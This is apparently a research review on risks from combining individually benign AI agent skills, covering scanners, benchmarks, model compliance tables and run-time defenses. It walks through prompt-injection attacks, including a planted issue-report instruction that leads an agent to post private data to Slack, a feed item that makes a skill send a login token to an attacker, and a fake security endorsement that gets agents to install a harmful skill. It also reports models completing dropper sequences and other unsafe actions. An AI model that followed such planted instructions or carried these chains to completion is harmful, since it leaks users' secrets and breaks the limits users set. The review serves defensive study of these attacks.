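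Guo and colleagues applied this to the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They found 499 skills with at least one of the nine types of risk and drew 75,373 edges between them. The edges joined all 499 skills into a single network, which the researchers interpret as evidence that risks can cascade through the whole registry.

This result follows almost inevitably from how the researchers drew the network. An edge joins any two skills that share a type of risk, whether or not one can pass data to the other. The 28,441 edges for fact poisoning are exactly the number of pairs among 239 skills, as we would expect if the researchers joined every skill with that risk to every other. Nine types of risk give at most nine such groups, and as few as eight skills with two types each could connect them all. The network is useful for showing that certain labels are common among popular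 skills, but it doesn't show which skills can pass data to each other.

### Links through files, variables and named calls

KnotScryer covers only handoffs that go through the agent, not data that skills exchange directly through shared file paths or environment variables. Gandhi and colleagues describe backup and debugging skills that exchange credentials through a shared folder without the agent having to read them. Their scanner includes a composite analysis that begins with such channels. It links two skills if one writes a file or sets an environment variable that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. For files and variables, it also traces what the receiving script does with the content, such as running it as a command or using it as a web address.

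Explicit links between skills are uncommon. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that only 8.92% of skills with external dependencies depend on another skill. Dependencies on software packages and online services are much more common. A scanner that relied on one skill calling another by name would therefore miss most pairs that an agent could connect.

Gandhi and colleagues add two methods for finding less obvious links. The first uses fixed rules to pair a skill that identifies targets, such as a list of files, with one that acts on targets, and a skill that issues a verdict, such as an approval, with one that acts on it. The second, which is optional, uses a language model to read the skills together and propose links that exist only through their instructions and the agent's context. The scanner then applies seven rules to the resulting graph, one of which reports any path of up to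 six links from a skill with sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.

In a separate request, a model checks each reported path. It has to quote passages showing that each skill on the path produces the relevant data and that the next skill uses it. It also has to show that the agent could pass the data between the skills in normal use, without the user choosing that particular item, and that the outcome would exceed what the user authorized. The scanner discards quotations it can't find in the files. These requirements resemble KnotScryer's conditions but add a judgment about what the user authorized.

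### Results on a benchmark and on GitHub

Gandhi and colleagues tested the composite analysis on a version of SCR-Bench, the benchmark of skill combinations from *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. Their version has 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. The scanner missed 3 risky sets and wrongly flagged 9 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.991. A language model that read the same skills without the graph missed 11 but wrongly flagged 362, for an F1 of 0.779. The graph and the later check mainly reduced false alarms.

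In a test on part of the benchmark, the scanner relied heavily on a language model to find links. With only file, variable and call links and the fixed rules, it detected 54.7% of the risky sets and produced no false alarms. Adding links proposed by the model raised detection to 99.2%, but the scanner also flagged 7.0% of the harmless sets. The final check reduced false alarms to 2.4% and detection to 95.4%.

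The scanner's near-perfect score on SCR-Bench may not carry over to real collections of skills. The benchmark consists largely of cases in which one skill supplies a target, an endorsement or an apparent approval to another, and the scanner's rules for targets and verdicts cover much the same cases. Gandhi and colleagues note that SCR-Bench was the only public benchmark with labeled combinations of skills.

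They also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, treating each skill in turn as new and all the others as already installed. Three outside analysts reviewed the paths that remained after the scanner's checks, and the researchers ended up with two composite findings.

One finding involves a skill that retrieves past conversations and a skill that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. An attacker files an issue report containing a hidden instruction, and the agent reads it. Later, when the user asks about past work, the history skill retrieves the instruction along with private information, and the agent may follow the instruction by posting to Slack. The two skills share no file or variable, and neither calls the other. The scanner found the connection only because the language model proposed it.

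The other finding involves a feed monitor and a skill that diagnoses login problems and has access to a login token. The attacker publishes a feed item containing a web address and an instruction to test it. If the agent passes that address to the diagnostic skill, the skill sends the token to the attacker's server.

The researchers ran both attacks in a sandbox with fake secrets. The Slack attack succeeded in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5. The token attack succeeded in 5 of 12 and 6 of 12, respectively. The scanner had flagged none of the four skills when it analyzed them individually.

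Combinations outside the two findings may still be unsafe, because the analysts looked for missed vulnerabilities only in a sample of individual skills. The scanner also matches only file and variable names that appear literally in the code, so without the language model it misses any name that a script computes as it runs.

### Why the counts differ so widely

The three counts of risky combinations are 14,356, 612 and 2. They measure different things:

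| Tool | Skills examined | What is counted | Count | Possible pairs per item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact | 651 individually safe skills from ClawHub | Pair-pattern matches judged plausible, extrapolated from 200 verdicts | 14,356 | 15 |
| KnotScryer | 13,598 clean skills from ClawHub | Chains from a source to a sink that passed automated checks | 612 | 151,000 |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 1,587 skills from GitHub | Findings that people reviewed and then demonstrated with an attack | 2 | 629,000 |

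The last column divides the number of possible pairs by the count, to adjust for the size of each collection. By this measure, KnotScryer and the GitHub scan differ by only about a factor of four, although one count is 306 times the other. SkillReact's matches are roughly 10,000 times as dense as KnotScryer's chains. These comparisons are rough, because chains can contain more than two skills and one pair can produce several matches.

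The collections differ in kind as well as size. SkillReact's 651 skills exclude any skill that both reads files and uses the network, whereas ClawHub can label such a skill clean. The GitHub skills come from some of the site's most popular repositories, and their authors may be more careful than the average ClawHub author. Nobody has measured the effect of these differences, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000.

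SkillReact and the GitHub scanner count different things, which explains a small part of the gap. SkillReact can count the same pair several times, and by Wang and colleagues' projection, its 14,356 matches correspond to about 8,567 pairs. The GitHub scanner keeps at most one path for each rule and pair of endpoints, apart from a separate allowance for paths that include the new skill.

Search limits probably matter more. SkillReact checks every pair, but KnotScryer limits path length, the number of links from each output and the number of chains reported under each policy, so a larger search might find more than 612. The GitHub scanner can't give the language model all 1,587 skills at once, so it selects likely partners for each new skill. Any link the model doesn't propose may never reach the later checks.

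The standards of proof also differ. SkillReact's reviewer judged whether a harm was plausible but did not have to identify how the data would pass between skills. KnotScryer requires evidence for every handoff, and in the later attacks, agents usually followed the chains it reported. For the two GitHub findings, the researchers required quoted evidence, human review and a working attack. Each added requirement removes false alarms but also some real risks that are hard to document, as KnotScryer's ablation shows.

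The 612 chains and the two findings are therefore closer to minimum counts for their collections, while 14,356 is an estimate of plausible risks that nobody has tested for handoffs. Running all the tools on one collection would show how much of the gap comes from the tools and how much from the skills. Gandhi and colleagues could not include SkillReact or SkillProbe in their comparison because they had access to neither implementation.

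## Whether the model carries out the combined action

Even when data can pass between two skills, the model may refuse to use them together for harm. Wang and colleagues directly asked nine models to download and run a program, and the responses ranged from always complying to always refusing. Installing a candidate pair did not make compliance more likely. When other researchers gave agents ordinary tasks with two suitable skills installed, some models did harm in most trials and others almost never did.

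### One harmful request, nine models

Wang and colleagues tested three candidate pairs that match the dropper pattern, in which an agent downloads a program, saves it and runs it. They put the text of both skills in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and then asked directly for the dropper sequence. They made the request three times per pair, for nine trials per model.

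The three Claude models ran in Claude Code with a shell and a file-reading tool. The researchers turned off all permission prompts, so only the model's own refusal could stop a command. Each trial began in an empty folder, with no saved settings, memory or other skills. The other six models had no tools. They received the request through a plain text interface, and the researchers graded their written replies.

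| Model | What the researchers graded | Full sequence | Download only | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Commands | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Written replies | 8 | 0 | 1 |
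| GLM-5.1 | Written replies | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Written replies | 1 | 1 | 7 |

For the Claude models, the full sequence meant issuing commands to download the file and then run it, whether or not the commands worked. Without the middle grade, a yes-or-no count of attempts would have put Opus 4.7 close to Haiku 4.5, although Opus 4.7 never issued the command to run the file.

Wang and colleagues do not pool the two groups, because a written reply is weaker evidence than a command. A model that writes out the steps has shown that it will help, but nothing happens until someone runs them. With a working shell, the same model might stop partway, as Opus 4.7 did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Haiku 4.5 each had nine full results, but this doesn't show that they are equally dangerous.

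Nine trials is also a small sample, so a model that refused all nine could still comply with up to about 30% of such requests in the long run. But the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is much too large to be chance, and a bigger test supports it. Across 13 dropper pairs, Haiku 4.5 attempted the full sequence in 36 of 39 trials and only the download in the other three.

### How far the ranking depends on the set-up

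Sonnet 4.6 was not always the most cautious of the Claude models. In another set of 81 trials, Wang and colleagues described pairs of capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skills. The trials covered three forbidden patterns and three ways of prompting: a direct request, an indirect request and a hidden instruction. Sonnet 4.6 issued a forbidden call in 10 of its 27 trials, Haiku 4.5 in 4 and the older Opus 4 in 3. When the researchers supplied real skill files, with a similar range of patterns and prompts, Sonnet 4.6 made no attempts in 80 trials and Opus 4 made none in 81.

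The dropper was also the easiest of the three patterns to elicit. It accounted for 13 of the 17 forbidden calls in the abstract trials, while credential theft accounted for one. Haiku 4.5 did not always comply, making no attempts in 24 trials with short skill files and patterns other than the dropper. The ranking in the table therefore holds for one request in one set-up and is not a general safety ranking.

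### The same request with different skills

These trials show that some models will attempt a dropper when asked, but not whether the pair of skills contributed. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the request fixed and changed only the skills in the system prompt. They ran each of the six models without tools three times per condition.

| Skills in the system prompt | Complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
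| None | 17 |
| Apple Notes skill only | 12 |
| Its partner only | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The dropper pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and the dropper pair had no more effect than two unrelated skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit request and the model's disposition explain most of what they observed. They do not claim to have shown an exploit of the combination.

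The drop from 17 to 11 might be partly chance. If all the trials were independent, a gap this large would arise about 4% of the time, but repeated runs of the same six models are not fully independent. The results for individual models suggest that some of the drop is real. With no skills, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials, so GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max must have complied in at least five of their six. With dropper pairs in the nine-trial test, the same two models complied in only four of 18. Perhaps a request to fetch and run a program looks more suspicious next to a notes skill than alone, but the researchers did not test this.

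The control has two weaknesses. First, 17 of 18 trials succeeded without skills, so no pair could have raised the rate much. An effect specific to the dropper pair could appear only in the rows with skills, and 18 trials per row are too few to detect a moderate effect. Second, the researchers did not run the control on Haiku 4.5, the only Claude model that issued the full sequence. Because models differed so much in the main test, they do not assume that the result applies to Haiku 4.5.

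### The objection from native tools

The control supports a broader objection to candidate pairs. A coding agent usually has a shell and an internet connection before the user installs any skills. It can already read files, send data out, and download and run programs, and skills give it no new privileges. On this view, a pair that combines file reading with network access gives the agent no new capability, and any warning about the pair would apply equally to an agent with no skills.

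This objection is largely right about what an agent with an unrestricted shell can do. Haiku 4.5 issued the dropper commands through a general-purpose shell that it would have had with no skills installed. The objection is weaker for agents with narrower tools, because a skill's script or account login may let them do something they otherwise couldn't. When Li and colleagues removed the sending skill in their email test, for example, the agent did not send the stolen data.

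The objection also doesn't account for why an agent would act. An agent with a shell could delete all of its user's files, but it normally has no reason to. A skill puts instructions for an operation in front of the model, and the model may follow them during a task even though the user didn't want that operation. The agent can then become a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, even if it has gained no new capability.

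If this reply is correct, adding skills should change how often an agent does harm even when its tools stay the same. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* by running the same harmful requests with and without benign skills. They used five small models, including GPT-5.4-nano, and three benchmarks that cover online services, computer use and simulated household chores. The agent received the three skills that best matched each request, all of which described legitimate procedures.

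Adding skills raised the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. The unsafe action rate also rose by 10.3 points, from about 43% to 53%. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, and it rose for every model on every benchmark. In one example, an agent without skills refuses a request to microwave a cellphone. With skills, it recognizes the danger but still puts the phone in the microwave and turns the microwave on.

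When the agent ran on Qwen3-30B, adding skills led to an unsafe action on 50 of the 151 requests it had handled safely without them. Only 11 of the 165 requests it had handled unsafely changed to safe outcomes. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe cases, the agent broke a safety rule but did not achieve the harmful goal, so a count of completed attacks would have missed them.

The effect depended on whether the skills fitted the request:

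| Text added to the agent's context | Average unsafe action rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Descriptive text unrelated to the task | 39.1% |
| Random benign skills | 43.4% |
| Benign skills matched to the request | 53.4% |

Random skills left the rate almost unchanged from its level without skills, and unrelated text lowered it. This makes the results easier to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' control, in which unrelated skills also lowered compliance. The tasks may explain the rest of the difference, since a model needs little guidance to download and run a file but may need a good deal for a task with many steps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the procedures from the matched skills and kept the descriptions, the unsafe action rate for Qwen3-30B fell by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark.

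These results count against the claim that skills add nothing to an agent that already has the tools. Zhang and colleagues did not compare pairs with single skills, so the results do not show that a particular pair is worse than either skill alone.

### Explicit requests and ordinary tasks

An openly harmful request tests whether a model refuses, which matters when the user is the attacker or when an attacker has taken over the user's account. For someone who installs two useful skills for work, the danger is that an innocent request leads to a harmful step during the task, perhaps through a web page or a skill's instructions. The model has to notice that step, and it can be poor at this even if it is good at refusing openly harmful requests.

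Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused the explicit dropper request every time, but Li and colleagues' attacks, which began with ordinary tasks, succeeded on 75.1% of the chains they tried against it. Li and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tended to stop when a danger sign was plainly visible, such as an outside address or an obvious planted instruction. Both models were much less reliable when the attack reached them indirectly, through a chain of skills.

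Planted instructions don't always work, though. Wang and colleagues saw no forbidden calls in the 27 abstract trials with hidden instructions, or in 17 further trials with instructions hidden in a file. Li and colleagues' success rate was probably higher because they selected chains in which one skill's output could reach the next, and tried each chain up to twice.

Tests of single risky skills show a similar contrast between refusing and noticing. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 263 risky skills from public marketplaces with an ordinary task that the agent could complete safely. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely in 20.5% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 17.9% and Opus 4.6 in 17.1%. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed by only seven of the 263 cases, although they had differed in all nine trials of the explicit dropper.

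The models differed much more in how often they warned the user. Sonnet 4.6 reported the risk in 79.9% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 47.9%. Some agents described the risk but took the unsafe action anyway, or warned the user only afterwards. The test involved one skill at a time, so these rates can't be applied to pairs. But they are a reason not to predict a model's behavior on ordinary tasks from its response to an explicit request.

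### Two skills and an ordinary task

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues tested pairs of skills on such tasks with their benchmark, SCR-Bench. Its first part, SCR-CapFlow, has 150 cases, each pairing a read-only skill that finds possible targets with a second skill that can act on them. For example, one skill might audit files and the other manage access to them. The harmful actions include changes to permissions, devices, network settings and scheduled jobs.

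The researchers ran each case five times per condition on nine models, in a sandbox with mock files and services. In the neutral condition, the agent had both skills and a task written in ordinary working language, with no instruction to form a harmful chain. In the explicit condition, the researchers told the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. The table shows the share of trials that ended in harm.

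| Model | Second skill only | Both skills, neutral task | Both skills, explicit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
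| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

With only the first skill, the rate was 0% for every model, and it was also 0% in the control condition.

The average of 33.6% describes none of the models well. Two models did harm in at least three-quarters of the neutral trials, and three did so in less than 5%. On the neutral task, the two Claude models did harm no more often with both skills than with the second skill alone. DeepSeek-V4 completed more than 90% of the cases, so the Claude models' low rates do not mean that the cases were too difficult to carry out. A low rate could mean either that the agent never connected the two skills or that it connected them and then stopped.

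Explicitly telling models to connect the two skills made little difference on average. Models that would connect them mostly did so without being told, which suggests that the ordinary task was enough to prompt them to.

### How much the scoring rule decides in advance

Much of the contrast between 33.6% with both skills and nearly zero with one follows from the scoring rule, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the combination makes the skills dangerous. A trial counts as a success only if the first, read-only skill discovers a target and the second skill changes that same target. An agent with only one of the skills cannot meet both conditions. Taken literally, the rule would make even the 1.4% for the second skill alone impossible, so Xie and colleagues must have scored those trials more loosely.

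The rule is meant to exclude trials in which an agent happens to use both skills for unrelated things, which is sensible. But if an agent with one skill found the target some other way and did the same damage, the rule would not count it. SCR-CapFlow therefore can't answer the objection from native tools. A better comparison would count every harmful change, however the agent made it. Another would give the agent only the second skill and name the target in the request.

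The results for both skills do not have this problem. They show that several models, given an ordinary task, will carry a target from one skill to another and complete a harmful change. The sandbox also let the researchers check for changes directly instead of relying on what the model wrote. They acknowledge that the sandbox leaves out the permission rules and irregularities of real deployments, so the rates may not hold there.

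*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that unmodified pairs of skills chosen for complementary capabilities caused harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. This comparison avoids the problem of the missing skill.

### When one skill vouches for another

Capability patterns miss some risks. In SCR-TrustLift, the second part of SCR-Bench, an agent is asked to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. The agent has only the request in the control condition, while in the other condition a skill that appears to be a security or review tool has first endorsed the installation. The researchers ran 401 trials per model in each condition.

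| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.49% | 97.76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00% | 96.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00% | 25.19% |
| Average | 1.10% | 83.89% |

This comparison is fairer than the one in SCR-CapFlow because the same event counts as a success in both conditions. An agent could install the harmful skill without an endorsement, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did 22 times, but the endorsement caused most of the installations. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which rarely did harm in SCR-CapFlow, installed the endorsed skill in all or nearly all trials.

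SkillReact's policy could not detect this effect. A skill that only returns a verdict may have none of the eight capabilities. If Cap(A) is empty, then Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) = Cap(B), so installing A beside a safe skill B can never complete a forbidden pattern. The reviewing skill causes harm because the model relies on its verdict, and a capability profile does not record that reliance.

The skill that the agent installs is itself harmful, so a per-skill scanner might catch it, and this case does not involve two individually safe skills. Relying on a security tool is normally sensible, and the agent errs here because the tool's endorsement is wrong. A registry might reasonably examine skills that issue verdicts more closely than their capabilities alone would justify.

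SCR-AuthBlur, the third part, provides weaker evidence that combining skills has an effect. It measures how often ten models approve risky requests in 118 decisions in areas such as privacy, finance and hiring. The models approved 15.7% of the requests when the surrounding context was unrelated, 27.0% when it was an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% when another skill had supplied a strongly worded assessment. More than half of the increase therefore occurred with just the ordinary description, which includes no output from another skill.

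On a subset of 52 decisions, the researchers also tested plain findings from another skill. The average approval rate was 18.4% with these findings, compared with 35.1% with the ordinary description and 39.6% with the strong assessment. A skill's output therefore did not always make approval more likely, and its wording seems to have mattered a great deal.

### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in these tests with newer ones. Wang and colleagues used a version of Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 and tested Opus 4.7 in May 2026. The newest models in SCR-Bench are GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Newer models are not always safer on these tests. GPT-5.5 did harm in 48.1% of neutral SCR-CapFlow trials, compared with 4.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

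*SEAM* (2026) tests later models, but on a different problem. Its agents operate a computer through the screen, and the harm in a task becomes clear only from information on separate screens. Each harmful task has a matching harmless version, which helps distinguish a cautious agent from one that rarely finishes any task. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

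| Model and effort | Harmful task: completed the harm | Harmful task: never finished | Harmless twin: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 0.7% | 0.9% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low | 3.6% | 26.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high | 0.2% | 94.7% | 24.2% |

Opus 5.5 has the clearest result. It stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of the harmful runs, though it also did so in 16.0% of the harmless ones. The 0.2% rate for GPT-6.1-sol at high effort is much weaker evidence of safety, because the agent failed to finish almost all of its harmful runs and three-quarters of its harmless ones. *SEAM* does not treat the near-zero rates at high effort as evidence of additional safety.

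These results are encouraging because noticing harm spread across several screens resembles noticing harm spread across two skills. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested these models on skills, and success on one kind of combined harm may not extend to another. Opus 4.5 did no harm in the neutral trials of SCR-CapFlow, but it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with an endorsement.

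## Checks at installation and limits at run time

To guard against risky combinations of skills, users can check each new skill against the ones they already have when they install it, or limit what the agent may do at run time. The installation check needs only the skills' files, but it raises many false alarms. Run-time limits apply to what the agent actually does, but nearly all of them also obstruct some legitimate work.

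### SkillReact's check of a new skill

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a user adds a skill. It consists of a gate, which accepts or rejects the installed set as a whole, and a report on pairs of skills.

The gate combines the capability profiles of the installed skills, adds the new skill's capabilities, and checks for forbidden patterns that the addition introduces. It blocks the installation if any new pattern has critical severity, warns the user if the new patterns have only high or medium severity, and allows the installation if there are no new patterns.

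The pair report compares the new skill with each installed skill separately. It lists every pattern that the two skills complete together but neither contains alone. For each pattern, it shows the matched text and the capabilities each skill contributes, so that a user or registry reviewer can judge the case.

Suppose a user installs three invented skills in this order:

| New skill | Combined profile | Newly completed patterns | Gate |
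|---|---|---|---|
| Expense reader {file read} | {file read} | None | Allow |
| Password vault {credential access} | {file read, credential access} | None | Allow |
| Weather skill {network outbound} | {file read, credential access, network outbound} | Data exfiltration (high), credential theft (critical), lethal trifecta (critical) | Block |

The pair report would list the expense reader and the weather skill for data exfiltration, and the vault and the weather skill for credential theft. It would not list the lethal trifecta, which requires all three skills. If the user removed the vault and tried again, the gate would only warn about data exfiltration.

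The two parts together take less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills. This excludes the time SkillReact takes beforehand to read a new skill and assign its capabilities.

### What the gate misses

The gate reports only newly completed patterns. Suppose the user accepts the warning about data exfiltration, keeps the weather skill and later adds a skill that reads tax returns. The installed set already matches the data-exfiltration pattern, so the gate allows the new skill without a warning, even though the files it exposes are far more sensitive. The pair report would still list the tax skill with the weather skill, but a user who looked only at the gate's verdict would not see that pairing.

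One powerful skill can have the same effect. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of both credential access and outbound network access in 397 of their 6,309 listings. A user who overrides the gate to install such a skill will get no further credential-theft alarms from the gate, whatever skills they install later.

Wang and colleagues say the check is complete for the combinations that their ten patterns describe, provided the capability labels are correct. Neither the gate nor the pair report can account for a capability that SkillReact's text patterns miss. The researchers suggest adding a small language model on the user's machine to read the instructions or the agent's planned commands. It could catch some of these cases, but it would be less predictable than a fixed rule.

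Skills can also change after installation. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 listings declared a dependency on outside software, and 2,830 of those had at least one dependency not fixed to a particular version. The code such a skill relies on can change without any edit to the skill itself, and a check that runs only at installation would not detect the change.

### How often the gate would interrupt users

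The published counts allow an estimate of how often the gate would block someone. Of the 651 individually safe skills, 64 have credential access and 212 others have network outbound. The gate blocks any set that includes both kinds, because credential theft is a critical pattern. By the same method as for candidate pairs in general, the chance of a block for a random set of k skills is at least

1 − [C(587, k) + C(439, k) − C(375, k)] / C(651, k).

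| Individually safe skills drawn at random | Chance of a credential-theft pair |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% |

Most of the remaining ten-skill sets would produce a warning, since about 96% of random ten-skill sets contain some kind of candidate pair.

Most of these alarms would be false. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the reviewer upheld about one in five pattern matches overall and 5 of 20 for credential theft. Ten-skill sets with at least one credential-theft pair have 4.6 such pairs on average, so a conscientious user would have to read several pairs of skills. Many people would probably override the gate or turn it off.

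The severity ratings don't help to separate real risks from false ones. The reviewer upheld 15 of the 100 matches for critical patterns, which the gate blocks, and 21 of the 80 for high-severity patterns, which only trigger a warning. Privilege escalation had the highest share of valid matches (9 in 20) but only triggers a warning, while the gate blocks the reverse shell, which had the lowest (1 in 20). Severity reflects how bad the outcome would be, so blocking a skill over a small chance of serious harm can still be reasonable, but users who see mostly false blocks have little reason to trust the next one.

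### Ranking alarms by evidence of data flow

A more usable tool would rank skill pairs highest when it has evidence that data can pass from one skill to the other. Flow-based scanners such as KnotScryer already collect that evidence, but they miss chains that agents will carry out, so a tool should rank the other matches lower instead of deleting them.

Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of Snyk, developed a ranking of this kind for agents' tools, called toxic flow analysis. It builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools and marks each tool's properties, such as how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would break security. It can also use records of what agents did in production, which would help distinguish tools an agent regularly uses together from those it never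 combines. The announcement gives no measure of how accurate the scores are.

According to Invariant Labs' *Issue code reference*, a toxic flow arises when an attacker can misuse a combination of individually benign tools. A data leak requires three components, including a tool whose output an attacker could influence and a tool that exposes private data.

Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a computer for agents, MCP servers and skills, and looks for problems including toxic flows. Snyk's published demonstration of a toxic-flow scan uses an MCP server, and the company does not say whether the scanner traces flows between skills.

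### Repairing a risky combination

Removing one of the skills is the simplest response to a confirmed risk, but the user may need both. Gandhi and colleagues built a module that looks for a safer substitute, edits a skill's instructions or code, or changes the agent's settings. They tested its recommendations on 55 findings from GitHub. Of these, 53 concerned single skills and two were the combinations their scanner had found.

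The researchers replayed each attack three times, withholding any approval that the harmful step required. They then granted the approvals needed for legitimate use and checked that the skill still did its job. For 47 findings, the attack failed in all three replays and the legitimate task still worked. Six other mitigations gave partial protection. The remaining two could not be tested because the sandbox's network restrictions blocked installation of the replacement skills.

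Three replays are few for an attack that often fails without any mitigation. The Slack attack had worked in only 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, and at that rate it would fail in all three replays 58% of the time even with no mitigation. To guard against this, the researchers required evidence that the mitigation had taken effect. They also played the user and refused every harmful request, which a busy person might not do.

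For the combination of a conversation-history skill and a Slack skill, the module looked for another way to send Slack messages. It considered eight skills:

- One would not run on the user's agent.
- Three sent messages without any approval step.
- One offered an optional review of drafts.
- Two relied on instructions telling the agent to ask first. Gandhi and colleagues count this as partial protection, because planted text may cause the agent to ignore the instructions.
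- One sent messages through a tool with its own permission setting.

The module recommended the last of these, with a setting that requires approval for every message. The original skill sent messages through the shell, so a user who had pre-approved shell commands had also pre-approved Slack messages. With the replacement, the user can keep shell commands pre-approved and still review each message.

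For the combination that leaked a login token, the module recommended a patch to a skill's code.

### Limits on skills and sessions

Suppose a user has the research assistant that only reads files and the API helper that only uses the network, and wants to stop the agent from leaking a contract. One option is to run each skill in a separate session, so that the contract's text is never in the model's context when it uses the API helper. The sessions also need separate folders, since the text could pass between them through a shared one. This is less convenient for the user, because the agent can no longer summarize a contract and post the summary to a client's system in one task.

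File and network scopes, which limit a skill to certain folders or services, are less drastic. Wang and colleagues suggest that registries require skill authors to state them. The current SKILL.md header is poorly suited to this. Pandey and colleagues point out that its "allowed-tools" field cannot express access to credentials or environment variables, and that four proposals in the standard's repository would add fields that could. They also note that Android developers tended to request more permissions than they needed, while skill authors who declare any permissions are more likely to declare too few than too many. Android blocks whatever an app has not requested, but skill authors face no penalty for an incomplete declaration.

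*SkillGuard* (2026) describes a way to enforce the permissions that skills declare. When a skill loads, SkillGuard adds its permissions to a list for the session. It checks each tool call against the list before the call runs, and asks the user to decide if the permission is missing, the call falls outside the declared limits, or the permission counts as dangerous. Because the list covers the whole session, it would include both the research assistant's permission to read files and the API helper's permission to use the network, so this check alone could allow both steps of a leak. The check would work better if the API helper's permission named a single server.

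*SkillScope* (2026) repairs the instructions and scripts of skills that have excessive privileges. The researchers tried the repaired versions of 95 skills in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae. The repairs remove capabilities that a skill doesn't need, but the research assistant needs to read files and the API helper needs the network, so this pair would stay the same.

A network allowlist restricts the agent to approved addresses and would stop it from sending the contract to an attacker's server. It gives less protection if an approved service can publish the data, as GitHub did in the attack that Willison cites. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to designing agents, recommends that a travel assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has composed. This stops the agent from hiding private data in a web address. An agent that researches topics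 across the open web could not work under this restriction.

Wang and colleagues also suggest asking the user to confirm when data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated network skill. Both skills stay fully usable, and the person who knows whether the transfer is intended makes the decision. But the software has to recognize the transfer, which is difficult when the model rewords the text. Each request also interrupts the user, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

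Another approach is to have the model check its own actions. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, built a guard called SkillSonar that is itself a skill. The operator instructs the agent to consult it before acting. The agent then judges whether each sensitive action still serves the user's task, and either proceeds, chooses a narrower action or asks for confirmation. In repeated runs with GLM-5, SkillSonar reduced the success rate of attacks from 48.2% to 10.4%. For families of attack not used in developing the guard, including privacy and data-flow attacks, the rate fell from 60.6% to 11.5%. The tests used malicious skills, so they don't show how well the guard would work when two legitimate skills are combined. SkillSonar also can't block a command itself and depends on the model to follow its instructions.

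### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposes a limit on the session as a whole, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta's example is an email agent. It could read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), work in a test environment without private data (A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B).

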